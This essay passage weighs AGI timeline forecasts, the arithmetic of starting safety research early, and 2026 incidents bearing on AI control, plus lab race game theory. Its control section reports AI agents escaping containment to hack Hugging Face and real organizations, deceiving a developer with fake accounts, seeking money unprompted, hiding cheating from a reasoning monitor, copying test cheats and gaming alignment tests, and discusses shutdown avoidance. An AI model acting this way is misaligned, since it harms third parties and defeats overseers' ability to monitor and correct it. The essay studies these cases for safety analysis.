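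| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | Two to three years |
| Amodei | 2025, largely repeated in January 2026 | A model that can do everything a person can, at Nobel level in many fields | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result | 5 to 20 years |
| Li | June 2026 | Doesn't engage with the term AGI | No date |
| Suleyman | 2023 | Considers arguments about when superintelligence will arrive a distraction | No date |

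### One name for several systems

Legg has been making these forecasts the longest. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He thought computers would soon be fast enough, so the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. When a commenter told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with his dates, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

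Shane Legg's recent forecasts are for a lower bar, "minimal AGI." The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he separates this from full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His test for AGI is still strict. A system would have to pass tests of all typical human mental tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. On November 25, 2026, he gave minimal AGI before 2028 a provisional 65% chance, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

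Hassabis means something closer to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", a test of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Hassabis is therefore now the more optimistic of the two, although their dates look alike. Legg's late-2025 forecast put full AGI in the early 2030s, while Hassabis now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

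Hunt (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis has cut his AGI timeline to two to three years, from three to five. The change is smaller than it sounds, because someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade already thinks 2029 is quite plausible.

Ng complains that companies make AGI sound close by defining it less strictly. In his January 2026 letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposed a test in which a judge designs several days of remote work for an AI system, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge reveals nothing in advance, developers can't tune a model to the test. But a month later, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported that his definition of AGI includes learning to drive a truck. A system could pass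 his test, which covers only remote work, without meeting that definition.

Google's definitions vary too. In April, Google (2025) described AGI as at least as capable as people at "most" cognitive tasks. Constantin reported that the DeepMind Institute's launch essay in September 2026 required AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, accused Legg of moving the goalposts by asking only for better than typical human performance.

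All this supports Li's doubts about the term "AGI". *A Definition of AGI* tries to fix the problem by defining it as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, which it measures using a psychological theory of human mental abilities. If forecasters shared this definition, they could at least tell whether they disagree.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI's progress has been most surprising in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. They expected it to take 30 years, but it took less than two. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in 2025, Marcus called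 it "pure fantasy".

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Human researchers still set the agenda for this work, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

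Performance on ordinary paid work is a better guide to how close AI is to AGI, as most people define it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the other leading models it listed.

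AI's ability to do AI research matters most for how fast its other abilities will improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

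The same models still make mistakes that people rarely would. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and slightly altered version. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

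### Which forecasts are holding up

Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" now looks very unlikely, and he has dropped it. His newer estimate of decades is harder to judge. An agent that matches a professional on 41.3% of projects would match one on all of three randomly chosen projects only about 7% of the time, so today's systems would presumably fail his test of remote work. But recent progress counts against his estimate. The odds of an agent doing a project well enough were about 1 to 39 in October 2025 and about 1 to 1.4 in November 2026, a 27-fold improvement. Another improvement of that size by the end of 2027 would raise the score to about 95%.

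That is a crude extrapolation from two scores, and the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones agents can already do. The extrapolation also covers only work on a computer. If Ng's standard for AGI includes driving a truck, he could be right about how far away AGI is even if AI does most office work within a few years.

Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. The mathematical results roughly match what he described, but only in one field, and he predicted a model that could do everything. A model that fails more than half of a set of freelance projects falls far short of that. At the World Economic Forum in January, he also said that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. That period ends next month. OpenAI's figures come from another company and concern research tasks, but they suggest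 that "all" was premature.

His reason for expecting fast progress has held up better than his dates. He thought models would get good at coding and AI research, and that companies would use them to build the next generation faster. He named chip manufacturing and training time as parts of this loop that AI can't easily speed up. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which fits his account but doesn't show how much faster the next model will arrive.

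The year's results bear out Hassabis's prediction that AI would automate coding and mathematics before natural science. In Davos he also said that finding the right question was much harder than answering one, and that one or two ingredients might still be missing. Since people still choose the problems, the proofs are weak evidence that AI can pass his Einstein Test.

The year Legg considered most likely for AGI has passed, and he agrees that it hasn't arrived, telling the Financial Times in September that it would be premature to declare it. But the range he gave in 2009 runs until 2036, and he made that forecast when most researchers avoided the subject. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* count against any claim that minimal AGI already exists, since a team looking for weak points would quickly find some. The errors don't show whether developers will fix them by 2028.

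Sutskever's range is 2030 to 2045, and nothing that happened in 2026 can contradict it. The drop from about 97% to 86% when models have to be consistent fits his complaint that they generalize badly, but the mathematical results are hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have practiced.

Todd compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that most people had expected too little, including experienced forecasters, AI researchers and himself. Most expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected in 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months. If that held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. Real AGI would presumably have large effects on employment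 and economic output, and Todd points out that these haven't appeared yet, as most forecasters expected.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose AGI is T years away and it takes L years of research to make it safe. If we wait W years before starting, we finish in time only if

W + L ≤ T

Safety research can safely wait at most T − L, where T is the time until AGI and L is the time the research takes. Research that takes 30 years can wait 170 years if AGI is 200 years away, but only 10 if AGI is 40 years away. If AGI is about three years away, as Hassabis forecast, even research that takes only five years would finish about two years late if it started today. The only remedies then are to do the research faster or to delay AGI. Amodei, whose own forecast was shorter, said in Davos that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline because it "would be better for the world", according to Digital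 Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

Nobody knows how long the necessary safety work will take, but one successful method gives a rough idea of how long a single step can take. Researchers published a way to train a program from human comparisons in 2017, and more than five years passed before ChatGPT brought it to the public. That method was for systems whose answers people could mostly judge, so a step for systems whose answers people can't judge may take longer.

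Nobody knows T either, so the decision depends on a spread of dates. PYMNTS cites a study in which AI experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2047, that AI could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 30% by 2037. Now compare starting ten years of research at the beginning of 2027 with starting it in 2037:

| AGI arrives | Chance | Start in 2027 | Start in 2037 |
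|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2037 | 30% | Too late | Too late |
| 2037 to 2047 | 20% | Ready | Too late |
| After 2047 | 50% | Ready | Ready |

Starting now makes a difference only in the middle row, so a chance of AGI in a century is no reason to hurry. A chance of AGI next year is also a poor reason to begin a ten-year project, unless the research would be useful half-finished, as it often is.

But the middle row can be very unlikely and still justify the work. Say its chance is only 1%, and that having the research ready would cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 5%. Starting now then lowers the overall risk by

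0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, that reduction is worth $50 billion. An early program that costs an extra $5 billion would be a bargain.

One way this argument could fail is if the disaster is far less likely than assumed. Ng estimates the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million. If the research would remove that risk entirely and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, starting now is worth only about $80 million, given the same 1% chance of good timing. Someone who believes Ng's number has a reason not to fund the program even if AGI is close. Ng's argument for waiting used to depend on when AGI would arrive, but it now depends mostly on the probability of extinction.

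Early work could also turn out to be useless. In the $50 billion example, the program breaks even at a 10% chance of producing something that applies to the systems people eventually build. Below that, it is better to wait until we know what those systems look like.

### Was the early research wasted?

The sceptic's best reply is Ng's claim in 2015 that nobody knew how to work productively on the problem. There is now some history to test it against. If Ng was right, most of the safety research from that period should have proved useless.

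Some safety work clearly didn't have to wait. The 2017 work on human comparisons is the best example. *Feature Visualization*, which Olah and colleagues published the same year, described a way to make pictures that show what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Researchers now look inside language models with methods that grew out of that line of work. In 2013 Sutskever and others showed that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make a network misidentify it. They weren't thinking about AGI, but the same general approach later produced strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training, so companies could learn about the weakness before criminals did.

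Other work has had much less effect so far. In 2016 Garrabrant, Soares and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, an elegant theory of how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. It has played little visible part in making today's models safer. In 2018 Legg and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a better way to penalize side effects and tested it on agents that moved around small grids, but chatbot developers generally rely on other methods.

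The successes mostly came from experiments on real neural networks, which remained the basis of AI as the networks grew. The work on ideal reasoners and small grids relied on more assumptions about how future AI would be built. We can't estimate a success rate from a handful of examples chosen with hindsight, but it would be surprising if the true rate were below the 10% needed to break even. Researchers also gained training from the less useful theory. Leike, for instance, studied idealized agents under Hutter before he worked on AI systems that learn from human comparisons.

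The biggest success, learning from human judgments, made chatbots safer, but it also made them pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for building more powerful ones. The method probably shortened both T and the remaining L, and nobody has measured which it shortened more.

Sceptics find it harder to argue now than in 2015 that nobody knows what AGI will look like, because companies have agents that prove theorems and do paid work. The best version of their objection today relies on Sutskever's view that something important is still missing. If he is right, the first AGI may learn in a way that current models don't, and some of the safety research on them won't carry over. But he forecast in 2025 that the missing piece could arrive in as little as five years, which would leave very little time to start that research again.

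## Whether capable systems will stay under human control

How long safety research will take depends largely on how hard it is to control a very capable system. Researchers hold two quite different views on how hard that is.

On one view, control is an ordinary engineering problem. Customers won't pay for a model that doesn't follow their instructions, so companies keep making their models easier to steer. Engineers find and fix faults while systems are still too weak to do much damage. On this view, skill at reaching goals also doesn't bring a desire for power, just as Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without any desire for the title.

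In the other picture, the trouble starts with training, which rewards results because developers can't see intentions. Suppose two models both give honest answers during training, one because it cares about honesty and the other because it has learned that honest answers score well. They earn the same reward, so training can't favor the honest one. Their behavior would differ only when the score-seeking model found another way to score well without anyone noticing. It would also have a reason to hide its aims, since developers would retrain it if they found out. Scores become less reliable as models become more capable than the people judging them, as OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments suggested.

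### Why different goals can lead to the same behavior

An instrumental goal, such as getting money, getting computing power, or staying switched on, helps with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very capable systems would pursue such goals unless their developers specifically prevented it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument.

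A recent incident at Anthropic gives a small real example. In a hacking exercise, the company asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data. The model decided that it needed an account on a software site, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. Anthropic found in the transcript that the model then looked for cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to get money. When the search failed, it found a free email provider and no longer needed money, so this was not a lasting drive to acquire wealth.

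Staying switched on can be useful in the same way. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 10% chance someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%, so a robot that can plan this far has a reason to do it, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell often uses this example. In an online debate in 2019, LeCun answered that developers would build safeguards into the goal, and that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to resist being switched off.

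LeCun's fix works in theory. If coffee is worth 1 point and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.2, a robot that disables it gets 0.8, less than the 0.9 it can expect if it leaves the switch alone. But in training, developers can penalize only what they catch. If they catch the robot with probability d, it gets an average of 1 − 0.2d for disabling the switch, which is more than 0.9 whenever d is below one half. The robot might then learn to avoid getting caught instead of to leave the switch alone.

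Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a similar result from a 2025 experiment. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a coding model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model extensively on that reward, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intent.

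### Where the seven stand

| Person | Will capable AI stay under control? | What would keep it there |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Well enough, though never perfectly | Raising abilities gradually and learning from failures, as aviation did |
| Li | It will remain a tool, and people must insist on that | Responsible choices by the people who build and govern it |
| Hassabis | Yes, with enough time and cooperation | Tests before release, and a coordinated slowdown if necessary |
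| Legg | Plausibly | Systems that reason about ethics before they act, in words people can read |
| Suleyman | Only if people impose firm limits | Specialized, subordinate systems that don't claim to be conscious |
| Sutskever | Not by default | AI that cares about sentient life, and a cap on its power |
| Amodei | Not guaranteed, but disaster isn't inevitable | Slower progress, so that safety research can keep up |

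Ng is closest to the view that keeping AI under control is an engineering problem, partly because GPT-4 refused to start a nuclear war when he tested it in 2023. Sutskever is furthest from that view. Until 2026, both sides had to rely mostly on small experiments like Ng's, on games and on analogies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It reduced their guardrails and gave them a standard set of problems in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI.

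*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. Two METR staff members investigated the hack with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

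The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these figures.

The incident is strong evidence that, in pursuit of a score, models will do serious things nobody intended and can organize themselves to do them, but it is much weaker evidence that they had any goal beyond the score. The setting was also unusual, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had weakened the training and filters that normally discourage hacking.

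In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar said the break-in was more about containment than about an attacker. He thought the outcome still depended on the security basics of the past three decades. He is right that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the break-in. But the models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, so better containment helps only while it stays ahead of what the models can do. OpenAI evidently didn't think containment was the whole problem either, because its remedies include changes to alignment training and more monitoring of models' reasoning.

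The investigation is also discouraging for plans to have AI help people supervise AI. The investigators used AI agents to go through the evidence, but the agents repeatedly left things out, made errors and were too confident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

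All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | The most worrying case, because it disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
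| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, but stopped when it realized its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

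Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration mistake, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company made the same argument in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now judged two behaviors misaligned. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

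There is good evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the incident after editing what it could see. When the signs that it was in a real system were clearer, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had simply been mistaken about where it was, the clearer signs should have stopped it. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

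Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to evade oversight. This is the most reassuring part of the assessment, because the worst fears about AI involve all three. But a model can mislead its overseers without trying to hide anything. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

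A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is less reassuring. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This involved deceiving a person, even if it served the assigned task.

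These cases also bear on Ng's comparison with aviation. The damage was limited and engineers learned from it, as he would expect. But Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and its fourth incident went unnoticed from January until August, whereas an airplane crash is noticed quickly.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied a milder kind of misbehavior in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. He registered his plans in advance.

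Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, often with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

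| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70%, compared with 32% after an empty record |
| At least one cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents | 44%, compared with 2% of agents without one |

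Vaid thinks agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. When he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

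An engineer could find these results encouraging. Vaid identified causes that developers can change, for example by accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The habit also hardly spread to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But by the rule that applied to Ng's trial, 84 clean results can't rule out that it would fail to report the test 3 or 4% of the time.

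The worry is that a company could test a model alone, see it cheat 7% of the time, and then deploy it in teams where it almost always cheats. But about four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Low risk, for a discouraging reason

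In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the danger from the models it had in mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR's best guess, in its review that October, was the same. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than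 the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and the remaining criticism makes it unlikely that METR was just being polite.

The reason for METR's verdict matters more than the verdict itself. A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they get stronger, even if nothing new goes wrong, while a risk that is low because they are aligned can stay low. The risk may rise soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

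### Are newer models better behaved?

Newer models show some signs of improvement. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its production models, and the same two newer models had the lowest rates on a new test. It suspected changes to its training were responsible, though it never found a single cause of the original problem.

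But better scores are hard to interpret, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't suspect a test and behaves perfectly when it does. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, the researchers will measure a rate of

(1 − a) · r

A fall from 80% to 30% could mean that r fell to 30%, or that r stayed at 80% while a rose from 0 to 62.5%. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the AISI disagree about whether the explanation is better training or awareness of being tested.

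Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might not have done so if they had thought real people could get hurt.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control. Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, adds that training may simply have taught models to game the companies' alignment tests.

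### What would tell the two readings apart

People who see control as ordinary engineering can give a fairly reassuring account of 2026. Companies asked models with weakened safety features to hack, and the containment failed. The damage was modest, the companies fixed the gaps, and the next models did better. Ng still called extinction warnings science fiction in mid-September, after both companies had published their assessments.

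Others see the same events as an early stage of what they feared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the behavior was "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had expected. The Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Hassabis called the year's hacks "warning shots".

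The two sides agree about most of the facts but expect different trends, so it would help to track both how often models misbehave and how much harm each failure could do. A drop in the failure rate from 80% to 30% makes failures about 2.7 times rarer, but if the next models can do five times as much damage when they fail, expected harm still nearly doubles. For the engineering view to be right, failure rates have to fall faster than the potential damage grows.

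Evidence on whether fixes carry over to new situations would also help. Anthropic now tests its models on exercises like the ones that went wrong, but a model could pass by learning to recognize that kind of exercise. Good behavior on unfamiliar work that the model had every reason to think was real would be strong evidence for the engineering picture. In an encouraging early result, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. If the same faults kept coming back in forms that were harder to detect, the worried side would have the better explanation.

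The clearest evidence for the worried side would be a model that secretly kept money or access after its task was over, because it would then be pursuing something beyond the task. Anthropic found nothing like this in its four incidents, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If an investigation would catch 90% of models with hidden aims, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would catch only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 17%.

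METR's doubts suggest that the catch rate isn't yet high enough to be very reassuring. Companies can estimate it by training some models to have hidden aims and seeing how many of those models their auditors catch, as Sutskever's Superalignment team planned to do. The result would be more convincing if the auditors came from outside the company and didn't know which models had hidden aims.

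## Whether those who fear AI should build it or slow it

Nobody can yet reliably find hidden aims in a powerful model. Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei all take the danger of such aims seriously, yet each helped found a company to build powerful models. They give much the same defense, that somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be at the front, where they can study the best models and influence everyone else. In January Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

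Whether and when powerful AI arrives depends on human choices. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and several of their leaders now say they would like to go more slowly. Powerful AI is coming fast largely because each company expects the others to carry on if it stops.

### Two labs and a pause

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally matched labs must each choose to race or pause. Each values a safe outcome at 100 if it finishes ahead, 80 if the two finish level and 40 if its rival finishes ahead. A disaster is worth 0 to both. The chance of disaster is 30% if both race, 25% if only one does and 10% if both pause.

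| | Lab B races | Lab B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A races** | A gets 56, B gets 56 | A gets 75, B gets 30 |
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 30, B gets 75 | A gets 72, B gets 72 |

If Lab A races alone, it has a 75% chance of avoiding disaster and finishing ahead, which is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75.

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does, getting 56 instead of 30 if Lab B races and 75 instead of 72 if Lab B pauses. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 56, although each would get 72 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

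Pausing alone achieves little here, because the other lab keeps going and the risk falls only from 30% to 25%. It would make sense for a lab whose lead was so big that a pause merely let its rival catch up, since that lab would get 0.75 × 80 = 60 by pausing and 56 by continuing. It would also make sense for a lab that didn't much mind losing. If Lab A valued its rival's safe success at 76 instead of 40, pausing alone would be worth 57.

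The case for building depends heavily on how bad it would be if someone else won. Each new lab's founders have thought the existing labs weren't careful enough, and they can't all be right that their own lab is the most careful.

A joint pause has a different weakness, which is that each lab gains a little by cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, after which both labs go back to racing on equal terms. Cheating is then worth

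75(1 − q) + 56q

This is less than 72 once q is above about 16%, so the inspections don't have to be perfect. But they have to be better if the prize is bigger. If finishing ahead were worth 120 instead of 100, inspectors would need to catch more than half of all cheats. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it gains a decisive lead.

Amodei's proposals for agreements with rival countries fit this reasoning. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists them from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared tests before release; a speed limit on self-improving AI; and a full pause. Amodei thinks each country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing AI development from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and so would have less reason to cheat.

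### What happens with more racers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race among n teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome, and it avoids disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing.

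If every team knows how skilled the others are, a leader that is ahead by Δ can afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ/e

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting corners and overtaking than by letting it win.

If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, they all choose

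s = μ/(n · e)

again up to a maximum of 1. Setting μ and e to 1 gives these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

These are extreme settings, in which a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But they illustrate the paper's two main results. Adding teams can make the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's margin over the runner-up. Surprisingly, the race can also become more dangerous when teams know more about each other, because teams in a close race learn that being careful could make them lose.

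That isn't quite an argument against inspections, because the teams in this model know how skilled each team is, not how careful it is, and they can't make agreements. Inspectors could still help by confirming that a rival is keeping its safety promises, but they could do harm if they also revealed that the rival is only two weeks behind.

AI companies sell their systems, so they already know a good deal about each other's abilities. This puts them closer to the more dangerous case in the theoretical model. But teams in the model can't learn safety methods from each other, which rules out a possibility that matters to the builders, that a careful newcomer could make the others safer.

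### Did the careful labs help?

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are the obvious test of whether people who fear AI should build it. Founders of all four worried about safety, but critics object that they added four more competitors to the AI race.

History supports much of the objection. Musk backed OpenAI because he worried about DeepMind's work at Google, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later made Google hurry. Anthropic's founders brought their experience of building GPT-3 at OpenAI to a company that now competes with OpenAI for customers. SSI has probably pushed its rivals the least, since it hasn't released a model, but investors have given it billions of dollars to build one.

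We can't know what would have happened without these companies. Google, Meta and others had the money and researchers to build large models, so someone else would probably have done it eventually. But if safety research needs time, a delay of a few years would have been valuable on its own.

The builders' best reply is that they have influence that outsiders don't. In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's employees. Within days, Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Huamani and Chan. OpenAI probably would not have responded to the same proposal from a university professor. This counts in Anthropic's favor, though Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until such commitments are firm and public.

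The builders also argue that building frontier models gives them the access they need for safety research. Anthropic, for example, could rerun the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence because it had the model. But METR and Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's agents without building competing ones. If a law gave qualified outsiders that kind of access, safety researchers would have much less reason to start another frontier lab.

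Neither reply supports SSI much yet, because it has published no research for its rivals to use. Its founder has recently influenced the debate mainly by signing a public statement.

### The July statement

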